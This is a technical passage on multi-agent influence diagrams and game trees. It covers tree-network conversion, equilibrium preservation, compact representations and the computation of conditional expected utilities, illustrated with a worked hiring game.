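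Averaging also discards information. Fox describes two warehouse robots, one of which fulfils orders and moves either quickly or slowly. The other sees how fast the first moves, then decides whether to patrol and repair whatever is broken. Moving quickly breaks something with probability 1/3, and neither robot observes the breakage before acting. If the first robot moves quickly and the second doesn't patrol, the first expects 5 for a fast delivery minus 3 × 1/3 for breakages, which is 4. The second gets 6 if everything is in order, so it expects 6 × 2/3, which is also 4. The reduced tree has four leaves instead of eight, and the leaf for this case shows only the payoffs 4 and 4, from which a reader can't tell that the game involves breakages.

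PyCID, the Python library that accompanies Hammond and colleagues' work, uses the reduced conversion and writes the tree to a file for Gambit, a free package for solving games. An analyst who plans to convert the tree back into a network should keep all the variables.

### Why any fully mixed profile will do

Inference in step 5 requires a decision rule at every decision node, but the rules aren't known yet because the game hasn't been solved. Koller and Milch therefore pick an arbitrary fully mixed strategy profile, meaning one that gives every action positive probability in every decision context. All such profiles give the same tree.

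To see why, take a chance node for variable $C$ whose label is $n$. The probability of the branch $c$ is

$$P_\sigma(c\mid n)=\frac{P_\sigma(c,n)}{P_\sigma(n)},$$

and each decision rule in $\sigma$ could in principle affect it. Consider a decision $D$ on which the tree has already branched. The label then contains the action $d$ and the values $\mathbf{pa}$ of all of $D$'s parents, so the factor $\sigma(d\mid\mathbf{pa})$ is the same in every term of the numerator and the denominator, and it cancels. If the tree branches on $D$ only later, then $D$ is not an ancestor of $C$ or of anything in the label, and the label contains no evidence about $D$ or its effects. Summing over $D$'s actions therefore gives 1 whatever the rule is. At a leaf, the label contains every decision together with its parents, so all the decision rules cancel.

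Take the version of the hiring game in which the employer also reads a reference letter. The tree then branches on Type, Attendance, Letter and Hiring, in that order. At the node "lazy, attends", the probability of a good letter is

$$\frac{0.7\;\sigma_W(\text{attends}\mid\text{lazy})\;P(\text{good}\mid\text{lazy})}{0.7\;\sigma_W(\text{attends}\mid\text{lazy})}=P(\text{good}\mid\text{lazy}).$$

The worker's rule cancels out of the fraction as long as it isn't zero. In the equilibrium where lazy workers never attend university, the fraction would be 0/0. The tree still needs a probability at this node, because it must describe what would happen if a lazy worker did attend. When the tree branches on every chance variable, the label contains all of the letter's parents, so one can look up the probability in the letter's table.

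The cancellation works only because the label contains everything that the player observed. If the tree started with Attendance and branched on Type afterwards, which Steps 1 and 2 prevent, the probabilities on the Type branches would depend on the worker's strategy. For example, the probability that a graduate is hard-working would be about 0.81 if every hard-working worker and one lazy worker in ten attended university, but 0.3 if everybody did.

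### Grouping positions into variables

The nodes of a tree are positions in the game, while the nodes of a network are variables. Converting a tree into a network therefore requires knowing which positions correspond to the same variable, and the tree doesn't contain this information. In the hiring tree, the worker acts at two positions. The analyst knows that both represent the same choice, whether to go to university, but the tree would look the same if they represented unrelated choices.

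Hammond and colleagues call a group of positions that stand for one real-world variable an "intervention set". It consists either of chance nodes or of information sets that belong to one player. Fox also allows sets of leaves, and states the conditions as follows:

- Every node in the set has the same number of branches.
- No path from the root to a leaf passes through the set more than once.
- Every path to a node in the set passes through the same intervention sets beforehand.

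The last condition replaces an earlier one, which required a player to have the same kind of knowledge at every information set in the group but placed no such limit on chance nodes. Under the earlier condition, the procedure could produce a cycle. Suppose chance decides which of two coins to toss first. If an analyst grouped all the tosses of each coin, each coin would come before the other on some path, and the merged graph would have arrows in both directions. Fox's condition rules out this grouping, but the analyst can use the variables "first toss" and "second toss" instead.

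An analyst who doesn't know which positions belong together can put each chance node and each information set in its own set. The conversion still works, but the network may be larger than necessary.

### From tree to network

With the intervention sets chosen, the procedure goes as follows.

1. Treat the tree as a graph whose edges point away from the root, and add an edge from every node to everything below it.
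2. Merge each information set into a single decision node. Keep an edge into it only from variables that have the same value on every path to that information set, because these are the ones the player knows.
3. Merge the nodes in each intervention set.
4. Split each leaf into one utility node per player, then merge any of a player's utility nodes that have the same parents.
5. Copy the probabilities and payoffs from the tree into the tables. If a combination of parents' values matches no path in the tree, give a chance variable the extra value ⊥ ("null") with probability 1, and give a utility node the value 0.

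With grouping, the worker's two information sets become the node Attendance, and the employer's two become Hiring. Type and Attendance both come before Hiring in the tree. Both paths to the information set "attended" go through "attends", but one goes through "hard-working" and the other through "lazy". So the edge from Attendance to Hiring stays, and the edge from Type to Hiring is removed. The leaves merge into one utility node for the worker and one for the employer, each with Type, Attendance and Hiring as parents.

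This is the hiring game's MAID with one unnecessary edge, from Attendance to the employer's utility. The procedure adds it because it draws an edge into every chance and utility node from every node that precedes it. The employer's utility table now has eight entries in four equal pairs, and an analyst who notices this can delete the edge and halve the table. Converting a network to a game tree and back can therefore preserve its strategies and payoffs but make it less compact, unless someone checks the tables for unnecessary edges.

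Without grouping, the worker has two decision nodes, "attend if hard-working" and "attend if lazy", each with an information edge from Type. The employer also has two, "hire if attended" and "hire if avoided". These have no parents, because no single variable has the same value on both paths to either information set. The leaves produce four utility nodes for each player, one for each combination of type and attendance. For example, the node for hard-working workers who attend has the parents Type, "attend if hard-working" and "hire if attended". Each node is 0 outside its own combination, so a player's four nodes add up to the correct payoff in every play.

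| | Network drawn by hand | With grouping | Without grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance nodes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decision nodes | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Utility nodes | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Entries in all utility tables | 12 | 16 | 64 |

The ungrouped network represents the same game, but the graph no longer shows that the employer responds to what the worker does. "Hire if attended" and "hire if avoided" are two parts of a plan, and both have a value in every play, though only one takes effect.

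Grouping the hiring tree's nodes produces no impossible combinations, but they appear if some variables exist only on some branches. Suppose graduates also sit a final exam, and the employer sees the result, which is up to chance. The tree has one exam node for hard-working graduates and one for lazy ones, and these form a natural intervention set. The resulting Exam variable also needs a value for workers who never went to university, so it takes the value ⊥ for them. A context such as "avoided university, passed the exam" can then never arise, so what a decision rule prescribes there has no effect.

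### What the conversions preserve

A tree and a network are equivalent if their strategies match up in a way that preserves every player's expected utility. The matching is straightforward. An information set in the tree corresponds to a decision context in the network, and a player uses the same probabilities over actions in both. Because a network can have extra contexts that don't matter, one tree strategy may correspond to a whole class of network strategies that differ only there. Write $f^i$ for the matching of player $i$'s strategies and $f$ for the resulting matching of strategy profiles. Equivalence requires that

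$$U^i_{\text{tree}}(\sigma)=EU_i(\pi)\qquad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every } \pi\in f(\sigma).$$

Both conversions satisfy this. The probability of a path in the tree is the product of the chance probabilities and the action probabilities along it, and the induced Bayesian network gives the same product. Each leaf's payoff is the player's expected utility given the leaf's label, and averaging these over the leaves gives the overall expected utility:

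$$\sum_{\ell}P_\pi(\ell)\,E_\pi[u_i\mid\ell]=E_\pi[u_i].$$

The definitions differ on which contexts don't matter. For Fox, these are the contexts that cannot arise under any strategy profile. Hammond and colleagues also include contexts in which every player always gets 0. Neither definition quite fits the ungrouped hiring network. Its node "attend if hard-working" has a context for lazy workers, which arises 70% of the time and in which the players can receive non-zero payoffs. But the action chosen at that node in that context affects nobody's utility, which is the property the argument needs. If we ignore such contexts, the worker's 16 deterministic strategies in the ungrouped network fall into four classes of four, one for each of the worker's four deterministic strategies in the tree. Deleting the two edges from Type to the worker's decisions would remove the surplus contexts.

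Converting a game in either direction preserves its Nash equilibria. Suppose that $\sigma$ is an equilibrium of the tree and that $\pi$ is a matching profile in the network. If player $i$ could gain by switching from $\pi^i$ to another strategy $\hat\pi^i$, then switching to the tree strategy that matches $\hat\pi^i$ would give player $i$ the same gain in the tree, with everybody else's behaviour unchanged. This contradicts $\sigma$ being an equilibrium. The same reasoning works from network to tree. Both equilibria of the hiring game, the one in which only hard-working workers attend and the one in which the employer rejects everybody, are therefore equilibria in both representations.

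The argument requires each player's strategies to match separately. If only whole profiles were matched, one player's change of strategy in the network might correspond to a change by several players in the tree, so the absence of a profitable deviation in one would not rule out a profitable deviation in the other. Hammond and colleagues mention only a matching of profiles in their definition, although their construction matches each player's strategies separately. Fox includes separate matching in the definition. Hammond and colleagues also prove results for stricter kinds of equilibrium, and they use a modified construction for players who may forget whether they have already moved.

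Each context in the network matches an information set in the tree, so converting a tree into a network doesn't make strategies smaller. Blum, Shelton and Koller (2011) point this out in *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games*, and it holds even when the network itself is much smaller than the tree. For example, a player who sees the values of 20 yes-or-no variables before acting has 2²⁰ contexts in the network, more than a million, and as many information sets in the tree.

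### Which form is smaller

For many games, the network is far smaller than the tree. In Koller and Milch's example of landowners building along a road, the network grows linearly with the number of owners, while the tree grows exponentially. But Koller and Milch warn that a naive network can be exponentially larger than an asymmetric tree, whereas Hammond and colleagues write that a network need never be larger than the corresponding tree. Each statement is correct for a different way of storing the numbers.

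Suppose three employers consider the same applicant in turn, each knowing the earlier decisions, and the game ends as soon as one of them hires the applicant. The applicant's payoff is 5 if the first employer hires, 4 if the second does, 3 if the third does, and 0 if none does. The tree has three decision nodes and four leaves. The obvious network has a decision node for each employer, so it includes a decision by the third employer even when the first has already hired the applicant. The table for the applicant's utility has eight rows. Four contain the payoff 5, two contain 4, one contains 3, and one contains 0.

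With 20 employers, the tree has 21 leaves, but the applicant's utility table has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows. The last employer's decision rule covers 524,288 contexts, but only one matters, the one in which every other employer has said no. Koller and Milch warn about this exponential growth.

Hammond and colleagues' claim depends on the network storing its probabilities and utilities as small trees instead of tables. For the three employers, the tree for the applicant's utility first branches on whether the first employer hired. If so, the payoff is 5. If not, the tree branches on the second employer's decision and then, if necessary, on the third's. This tree contains four payoffs, while a table would contain eight. With 20 employers it contains 21, as many as the game tree has leaves.

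The same trick works for any finite game in which no path passes through an information set twice. Every information set and every chance node gets its own variable without parents, and each player's utility tests these variables in the same order as the game tree. The tree inside the utility node is then a copy of the game tree, so the network is no larger, apart from some bookkeeping. But such a network has little advantage over the tree, because its graph doesn't show who observes what. The guarantee on storage size therefore doesn't ensure that a small network is also informative.

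Ordinary tables can also stay small if the analyst chooses the variables well. Blum and colleagues say that, "with care", one can build a MAID no larger than a given tree, though they leave out the details. In the example with 20 employers, one can add a chance node after each decision except the last to record whether the applicant is still available. Its parents are the previous availability node and the latest decision. Each employer then needs to see only whether the applicant is available, which makes two contexts instead of up to 524,288. The applicant's utility splits into 20 nodes, one for each employer. The availability tables have 74 rows in total, and the applicant's utility tables have 78. The tree has only 21 payoffs, but the tables now grow linearly with the number of employers.

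### Context-specific independence

The tree-shaped tables come from work on Bayesian networks. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, a conference paper from 1996 that later went online, studied variables that are independent in some circumstances but not in others. A missing edge can't express this, because it means that one variable never depends directly on another. In their notation, $X$ is independent of $Y$ given $Z$ in the context $c$ if

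$$P(X\mid Z,c,Y)=P(X\mid Z,c)$$

whenever the conditions on the left have positive probability. Here $c$ is one particular assignment of values to some other variables.

In one example, a yes-or-no variable has three yes-or-no parents, so its table needs eight distributions. When the first parent is true, the other two make no difference, and a single distribution replaces four. A tree-shaped version of the table therefore needs at most five distributions. By 1996, two commercial programs for Bayesian networks had features that made such regularities easier to enter.

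Boutilier and colleagues also show how to read these independences from the graph. One fixes the context, deletes every edge that has no effect in it, and applies ordinary d-separation to what remains. In the hiring chain, once the first employer has hired the applicant, the other employers' decisions no longer affect the applicant's utility, so one can delete the edges from those decisions to that utility. Koller and Milch suggested this approach as a way to combine the advantages of trees and networks.

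A tree-shaped table has to test its variables in some order, and a poor order can hide an independence. In the worst case, even the smallest tree is exponentially larger than the shortest logical description of the same table. Tree-shaped tables also don't help much when the direction of influence varies, as in Fox's example where A sometimes depends on B and B sometimes depends on A. A game tree can order A and B differently on different branches, but a network must be acyclic whatever the shape of its tables, so the analyst has to redefine the variables, as with the two coins.

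### Temporal action-graph games

Some games have much structure that neither an ordinary tree nor an ordinary MAID captures. *Temporal Action-Graph Games* (Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Pfeffer, 2012) describes 20 cars approaching a tollbooth with three lanes, in four waves of five. The drivers in each wave choose lanes at the same time, after seeing how many cars are already in each lane. A driver's utility falls with the number of cars that chose the same lane earlier or at the same time.

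If a driver in the last wave has a utility node whose parents are all 20 choices, its table has 3²⁰ entries, about 3.5 billion. But the driver's utility depends only on the chosen lane and the number of cars in it. The irrelevance of the other lanes is a context-specific independence, and Jiang and colleagues call the irrelevance of which cars are in the lane "anonymity". Tree-shaped tables can exploit the context-specific independence but not anonymity, because a tree that tests one driver after another must still track the count along every branch.

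A temporal action-graph game attaches utilities to actions instead of players. If cars choose lanes in successive waves, for example, each lane has a running count of the cars that have chosen it. Each lane also has a function for each wave that maps this count to the utility of choosing the lane. With three lanes, four waves and counts of up to 20, the utility functions need about 240 numbers.

The format can also represent cases where what a player sees depends on what others did. In another example, ice-cream vendors choose places along a beach over several days, and each sees only the stands near their own home, so whether a vendor observes an earlier choice depends on the place chosen. An information edge in a MAID always passes on the whole value of its parent, so a MAID would need additional nodes for what each vendor sees.

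Jiang and colleagues prove that any MAID can be converted into a temporal action-graph game without taking up more space. Converting directly in the other direction can make the game exponentially larger, because the node for each count has all the earlier decisions as parents. They avoid this by adding drivers to each count one at a time and giving each intermediate total its own chance node, so that each counting node has at most two parents. The resulting MAID is only polynomially larger than the original game. Like the availability nodes in the hiring chain, these chance nodes summarize the part of the past that still matters.

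The size of the representation greatly affects computation. Jiang and colleagues calculated expected utilities in tollbooth games with three lanes and five cars per wave. A standard inference algorithm on the direct network ran out of memory with more than one wave. With the intermediate counts added, the same algorithm could handle five waves. Their own algorithm, which also processes the waves in order, took 1,279 seconds for 14 waves, about as long as the standard one took for five.

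## Computing a player's conditional expected utility

An employer who sees that an applicant went to university wants to know how much hiring them is worth on average. This value is a conditional expected utility, which depends on the decision context (the applicant went to university) and the action (hiring). A player who knows this value for every action in every context can work out a best response to the other players, and many methods for finding equilibria compute it repeatedly.

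### The calculation step by step

Suppose player $a$ controls the decision node $D$. The calculation goes as follows.

1. Give every other decision node a decision rule, including any other nodes that belong to player $a$.
2. Give $D$ any rule that puts positive probability on every action. The network is now an ordinary Bayesian network.
3. Enter a decision context $\mathbf{pa}_D$ and an action $d$ as evidence.
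4. Infer the distribution of the variables that the player's utility depends on.
5. Average the utility over that distribution.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every action in every context.

For a MAID, the result is

$$E_\sigma[u_a\mid d,\mathbf{pa}_D]=\sum_{U\in\mathcal{U}_a}\;\sum_{\mathbf{pa}_U}U(\mathbf{pa}_U)\,P_\sigma(\mathbf{pa}_U\mid d,\mathbf{pa}_D).$$

In a network-form game, each player has a single utility function, so a player's conditional expected utility is the sum of $u_a(x)\,P_\sigma(x\mid d,\mathbf{pa}_D)$ over all complete plays $x$. Lee and Wolpert define the player's best response as the action that maximises this sum.

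In the hiring game, suppose that hard-working workers attend university with probability 0.9 and lazy ones with probability 0.2. The employer's utility depends on Type and Hiring. Hiring is part of the evidence, so the employer only has to infer Type. The probability that a worker attends is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and a graduate is therefore hard-working with probability 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.659. Hiring a graduate is worth

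$$E[u_E\mid\text{hires},\text{attends}]=\frac{0.27\times 3-0.14\times 2}{0.41}\approx 1.293.$$

A non-graduate is hard-working with probability 0.03 / 0.59, or about 0.051, and hiring one has an expected utility of −1.746. Rejecting an applicant has a utility of 0 in both contexts. The employer should therefore hire graduates and reject everyone else, for an expected utility of 0.41 × 1.293 + 0.59 × 0 = 0.53.

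### From the best action to the best rule

The employer found the best rule by choosing the best action in each context separately. Koller and Milch state the general result that, with all the other rules fixed, a decision rule is optimal exactly when, in every context of positive probability, it uses only actions that maximise the conditional expected utility. They omit the proof, which is short.

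Let $\delta$ be the rule at $D$, and let $R(x)$ be the product of all the other probability tables and decision rules, so that $P_\sigma(x)=\delta(d\mid\mathbf{pa}_D)\,R(x)$. Grouping the plays by context and action gives

$$EU_a=\sum_{\mathbf{pa}_D}\sum_d \delta(d\mid\mathbf{pa}_D)\,\mu(d,\mathbf{pa}_D),\qquad \mu(d,\mathbf{pa}_D)=\sum_{\text{other variables}}R(x)\,u_a(x).$$

*PGM Programming Assignment*, a course exercise on influence diagrams, calls $\mu$ the "expected utility factor". It equals the conditional expected utility multiplied by the probability of the context. That probability does not depend on $\delta$, because $D$'s parents come before $D$ in the graph. Therefore

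$$EU_a=\sum_{\mathbf{pa}_D}P_\sigma(\mathbf{pa}_D)\sum_d\delta(d\mid\mathbf{pa}_D)\,E_\sigma[u_a\mid d,\mathbf{pa}_D].$$

The player can choose $\delta$ separately in each context, so maximising the total means maximising each context's inner sum. The inner sum is a weighted average of the actions' values, so it is largest when all the weight is on actions with the highest value. If several actions tie for the highest value, any mixture of them is optimal. A context with probability zero contributes nothing to the total, so the choice there doesn't affect whether $\delta$ is optimal.

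The result avoids a search through all the rules. If a decision has $k$ actions and $m$ parents with $n$ values each, there are $k^{(n^m)}$ deterministic rules. The employer has only four rules, but a yes-or-no decision with five yes-or-no parents has 2³², more than four billion. The table for $\mu$ in the second case has only 64 entries, and one can read off the best action in each of the 32 contexts.

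One can also skip dividing by the context's probability, because it is the same for every action. In the hiring game, $\mu$ is then 0.53 for hiring a graduate, −1.03 for hiring a non-graduate, and 0 for rejecting either, so the choices are the same.

### The player's own rule cancels out

Step 2 allows any rule at $D$ that gives every action positive probability. This may seem odd, since the purpose of the calculation is to find the rule at $D$. But the result is the same for all such rules. Lee and Wolpert prove this within a theorem about players who estimate expected utilities by sampling, and the argument applies equally to exact calculation. By the definition of conditional probability,

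$$E_\sigma[u_a\mid d,\mathbf{pa}_D]=\frac{\sum\delta(d\mid\mathbf{pa}_D)\,R(x)\,u_a(x)}{\sum\delta(d\mid\mathbf{pa}_D)\,R(x)}=\frac{\sum R(x)\,u_a(x)}{\sum R(x)},$$

where each sum runs over the variables other than $D$ and its parents. The evidence fixes both the action and the context, so $\delta(d\mid\mathbf{pa}_D)$ is the same number in every term and cancels.

For example, if the employer currently hires graduates with probability $h$, the value of hiring one is

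$$\frac{0.27h\times 3-0.14h\times 2}{0.27h+0.14h}=\frac{0.53}{0.41},$$

whether $h$ is 1 or 0.01. If $h$ is 0, the fraction becomes 0/0, even though an employer who never hires graduates can sensibly ask what hiring one would be worth. Putting a positive probability on every action avoids the problem, and a uniform rule is the simplest choice.

The cancellation requires entering the whole context as evidence. If only the action were entered, $\delta$ would vary from term to term, and the action would become evidence about what the player had seen. The proof also assumes that the rule governs a single node. This assumption fails when a player can't tell two of their own decisions apart and must use the same rule at both.

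### Why the other players' rules matter

The other players' rules are factors of $R(x)$, and they don't generally cancel. For example, the worker's rule affects what the employer can infer from a degree, as the following table shows. The share of hard-working workers in the population and the payoffs are the same in every row.

| Attendance, hard-working | Attendance, lazy | Share of graduates who are hard-working | Value of hiring a graduate | Value of hiring a non-graduate |
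|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.659 | 1.293 | −1.746 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.391 | −0.043 | −1.516 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.087 | −1.565 | 1.871 |

Hiring is worthwhile when the applicant is hard-working with probability above 0.4. If hard-working workers attend with probability 0.9, the employer should therefore hire graduates as long as lazy workers attend with probability below about 0.58. In the last row, the workers who go to university are mostly lazy, and the employer does best by hiring only non-graduates.

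Workers, by contrast, know their own type but have to predict the employer's later decision. If the employer hires graduates with probability $g$ and non-graduates with probability $n$, a hard-working worker expects a utility of $5g-1$ from attending university and $5n$ from avoiding it, so attending is better when $g$ exceeds $n$ by more than 0.2. A lazy worker expects $5g-6$ from attending, which is at most −1, and at least 0 from avoiding. Lazy workers who attend one time in five would therefore do better never to attend, whatever the employer does.

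The same calculation can measure the value of an observation. *PGM Programming Assignment* has students compare medical tests by subtracting the best expected utility achievable without an information edge from the test to the decision from the best achievable with it. If the employer couldn't see who had attended, the best policy would be to reject everyone, which earns 0, so seeing Attendance is worth 0.53. This assumes that the worker's behaviour stays the same, but nobody would study for a degree that the employer couldn't see. In the equilibrium where exactly the hard-working attend, the employer earns 0.9, and without the edge it earns 0. The value of information for a single decision-maker therefore need not equal the difference that the information makes in equilibrium.

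### Contexts that never arise

If a context has probability zero, conditioning on it means dividing by zero. Whether one can still give the actions a value depends on why the context never arises.

In the equilibrium where the employer rejects everybody and no worker attends university, the employer never sees a graduate. The value of hiring one then depends on how often we suppose each type of worker attends by mistake. If both types do so equally often, a graduate is hard-working with probability 0.3 and hiring is worth −0.5. If only hard-working workers do, hiring is worth 3, and if only lazy ones do, it is worth −2. Any value in between is also possible, and nothing in the network favours one over another. The analyst has to decide which beliefs would be reasonable, and stricter definitions of equilibrium restrict these beliefs in different ways. A program that computes $\mu$ avoids the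 division by zero, but it gets 0 for every action when the context has probability zero and so treats them all as equally good.

The value is easier to find if the player's own earlier choice is the only reason the context never arises. Take the game of choosing left or right twice, which pays 1 for two lefts, 2 for two rights and 0 otherwise, and suppose that a single player makes both choices and remembers the first. After choosing right, the player gets 2 from choosing right again and 0 from choosing left. This holds even if the player never chooses right first, because the context includes the earlier choice and everything the player knew when making it, so the rule for that choice cancels too.

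This case matters because Koller and Milch's condition ignores contexts of probability zero. Suppose the player's rule at both nodes is "always left". Left is optimal at the first node because the player will choose left at the second node either way. The rule at the second node also counts as optimal because the context "chose right first" never arises. Both rules meet the condition, but the player gets 1 instead of 2. The game is therefore a counterexample to a lemma in the same paper, which states that a player with perfect recall can't gain by changing several decision rules if each rule is optimal given the others. The lemma holds if the rules must also be optimal in contexts that the player's own choices rule out. Koller and Milch's algorithm for finding equilibria avoids this problem by starting from a fully mixed profile, so that the player compares the actions in every context.

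Hammond and colleagues distinguish between these two standards when they ask what a player needs to know to choose a rule. If a rule must be optimal only in contexts with positive probability, the share of hard-working people matters to the worker's rule, because if the share were zero, any behaviour by hard-working workers would be optimal. If the rule must be optimal in every context, the share doesn't matter, and a hard-working worker simply compares $5g-1$ with $5n$.

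### Which parts of the network matter

In a large network, many nodes are irrelevant to a particular decision. Koller and Milch first drop the player's utility nodes that are not descendants of the decision, because the decision can't influence them. This doesn't change the ranking of the actions, but the dropped utilities must be added back to get the player's total expected utility.

D-separation then shows which probability tables and decision rules can affect the answer. To test a node, one adds an imaginary parent whose values stand for different possible tables at that node. If, given the action and the context, no open path leads from this parent to the variables that the utility depends on, the node's table cannot affect the answer. Koller and Milch call the remaining nodes "requisite probability nodes". The Bayes-Ball algorithm finds all of them in time proportional to the size of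 the network.

In the story of the two neighbours, Bob sees that his tree is sick and considers calling a tree doctor. He cares about the doctor's fee and whether the tree dies. The tree's death depends directly on its sickness and on whether the doctor comes, so Bob can look up its probability in one table. He doesn't need to know how likely Alice was to poison the tree, because knowing that it is sick blocks the path from the poison to the tree's death. Alice's later decision about her patio doesn't matter either, since it affects neither the tree nor the fee.

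The employer can't ignore the worker's rule in the same way, because the employer needs it to infer Type from Attendance. If we added an imaginary parent to Attendance, Attendance would be a collider between that parent and Type, and since the employer knows Attendance, the path between them would be open.

D-separation also saves work when comparing actions. Once a player knows the values of a decision's parents, the decision gives no further information about any variable except its descendants. In the hiring game, a graduate is hard-working with probability 0.659 whether the employer hires or rejects them, so one calculation is enough for both actions. Lee and Wolpert use this property to avoid resampling variables that don't descend from a pilot's decision for every move the pilot considers.

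### Eliminating variables one at a time

After dropping the irrelevant nodes, one still has to sum over the remaining unobserved variables. Listing every combination of their values works for small networks, but variable elimination is usually faster. It removes one variable at a time by multiplying together only the tables that include that variable, then summing over its values. This produces a new table over the other variables in those tables.

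Suppose that the employer also reads a letter from a referee. The referee forms a favourable opinion of a hard-working worker with probability 0.8 and of a lazy one with probability 0.3. A referee with a favourable opinion writes a good letter with probability 0.9, and one with an unfavourable opinion, perhaps out of kindness, with probability 0.2. The employer sees the letter but not the opinion. For a graduate with a good letter, the expected utility factor for hiring is

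$$\sum_t P(t)\,\sigma_W(\text{attends}\mid t)\,u_E(t,\text{hires})\sum_o P(o\mid t)\,P(\text{good}\mid o),$$

where $t$ is the worker's type and $o$ is the referee's opinion.

The inner sum eliminates the opinion. It equals 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 for a hard-working worker and 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 for a lazy one. Eliminating the type then gives 0.27 × 0.76 × 3 − 0.14 × 0.41 × 2 = 0.5008. The same steps without the utility give the probability of the context, 0.2626. Dividing 0.5008 by this probability gives an expected utility of about 1.907 for hiring a graduate with a good letter. The expected utility is 0.198 for a graduate with a bad letter and −1.548 for a non-graduate with a good letter. The employer should therefore still hire all graduates and no one else. The letter changes the employer's estimates but none of the decisions, so its value as information is zero.

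Elimination saves almost no computation with one referee. If ten referees form their opinions and write independently, the type and the opinions have 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations, but elimination needs only 20 two-term sums, one for each referee and type, and a final sum over the two types.

The elimination order matters, however. Eliminating Type first would produce a table over all ten opinions, with 1,024 entries, because Type connects them. Inference software generally uses heuristics to choose an order, and Jiang and colleagues point out that these may not find the best one.

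The method also becomes harder to use with ten letters, because the employer now has 2¹¹ contexts, one for each combination of letters and attendance. Evaluating one context takes little computation, and someone who has received a particular application can evaluate that context alone. An analyst who needs the employer's whole rule has to account for all of them.

### Treewidth and the cost of inference

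The size of the largest table that elimination creates depends on how the variables are connected. The standard measure of this is treewidth, which is small for graphs that resemble trees. To find it, one joins every pair of parents that share a child and ignores the directions of the arrows. One then adds edges until every cycle of four or more nodes has an edge between two nodes that are not neighbours in the cycle, keeping the largest group of mutually connected nodes as small as possible. The treewidth is the size of that group minus one.

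The chain Type → Attendance → Hiring has treewidth 1. In the full MAID, the worker's utility node has all three variables as parents, so these four nodes form a fully connected group and the treewidth is 3. Exact inference takes time exponential in the treewidth. With yes-or-no variables, tables can have up to 2⁴ = 16 entries at treewidth 3 and up to 2³¹, about two billion, at treewidth 30. If the treewidth stays below a fixed limit as the network grows, the time grows only polynomially.

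Utilities can make inference harder than it would be with the chance and decision nodes alone. For example, if the variables of a network-form game form a chain of 50 yes-or-no nodes and the utility is an arbitrary function of all of them, computing the expected utility may involve averaging over 2⁵⁰ cases.

A utility that splits into a sum of smaller terms avoids this, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. *PGM Programming Assignment* has students solve the same problem both by combining all the utility nodes into one table and by finding the expected utility factor for each node and adding the results. Handling the nodes separately keeps the tables small but repeats some of the inference.

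No known method is fast for every network. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) points out that MAIDs inherit this difficulty from Bayesian networks. Deciding whether a probability in a Bayesian network exceeds a given threshold is PP-complete. PP is the class of problems equivalent to deciding whether more than half of a computation's possible random runs end in "yes". It includes all of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so computer scientists don't expect a fast general algorithm.

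Choosing a best response can be even harder. Fox and colleagues consider whether a player has any strategy that earns more than a given amount against the others' fixed strategies. They show that this problem is NP-complete even when the treewidth is bounded, because a player with many decisions may have to coordinate them. If the player has a limited number of decisions and each has a limited number of parents, the problem is PP-complete, and so no harder than inference. It becomes tractable if the treewidth is also bounded. The employer's problem is tractable because it has one decision with one parent in a small graph.

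If exact inference is too slow, or if variables such as aircraft positions are continuous and the integrals have no closed form, one can estimate the expected utilities by sampling.

### Using the order of play

Treewidth depends only on how the nodes are connected, so a method that also uses the content of the tables or the order of events can be faster. In the tollbooth game, a driver in the last wave cares only about the number of cars in each lane. The first 15 drivers can choose among the three lanes in 3¹⁵ ways, more than 14 million, but these produce only 136 combinations of lane counts.

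Jiang and colleagues process the waves in order and, after each wave, keep only the probabilities of the variables that can still matter. In this game those are the lane counts, because drivers see nothing else about the past. The counts d-separate earlier choices from later ones, so the distribution after one wave is enough to compute the distribution after the next. The running time then grows linearly with the number of waves if the number of lanes is fixed. If later drivers could see individual choices from several waves earlier, the algorithm would have to keep those choices too, and its tables could grow exponentially.

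In the ice-cream vendor game, a standard inference algorithm ran out of memory beyond three days on the direct network and beyond four on a network with intermediate counts. Jiang and colleagues' algorithm handled a 15-day game in about the time the standard algorithm took for the four-day game.

*Bayesian Action-Graph Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2010) also uses inference to compute expected utilities, in games where players have private types and move simultaneously. Its representation can express any such game and is compact when, for example, players are interchangeable or a player's payoff depends on only a few of the available actions. A strategy profile again induces a Bayesian network. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the players' types are independent, or if the network has constant treewidth once it includes nodes for the intermediate counts.

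### Checking the results

The conditional expected utilities, weighted by the probabilities of their contexts and actions, must add up to the player's overall expected utility. The best rule for a player isn't always the best one to use for this check. The employer's best rule never hires a non-graduate, so an error in the figure of −1.746 would go unnoticed. Hiring everybody uses both hiring values, and its overall expected utility needs no inference:

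$$0.41\times 1.293+0.59\times(-1.746)\approx -0.5=0.3\times 3-0.7\times 2.$$

The inferred probabilities, weighted by the shares of graduates (0.41) and non-graduates (0.59), must also average to the original ones. Graduates are hard-working with probability 0.659 and non-graduates with probability 0.051, and 0.41 × 0.659 + 0.59 × 0.051 ≈ 0.3, the share of hard-working people in the population.

Another check is to convert the network into a game tree, which must give the same expected payoffs. When the employer hires only graduates, play reaches the leaf "hard-working, attends, hired" with probability 0.27 and the leaf "lazy, attends, hired" with probability 0.14. The employer gets 0 at every other leaf that play can reach, so the tree gives 0.27 × 3 − 0.14 × 2 = 0.53, the same as the network. The same two leaves give the worker 0.27 × 4 − 0.14 × 1 = 0.94. Summing over the worker's contexts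 also gives 0.3 × 0.9 × 4 + 0.7 × 0.2 × (−1) = 0.94.

These checks can reveal mistakes in the inference but not in the network. If the analyst had accidentally drawn an edge from Type to Hiring, for example, the network and the converted tree would both give 0.9 instead of 0.53. To find that error, the analyst would have to draw a tree directly from the story and compare its information sets with the network's decision contexts.

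## When a choice is evidence about the rest of the game

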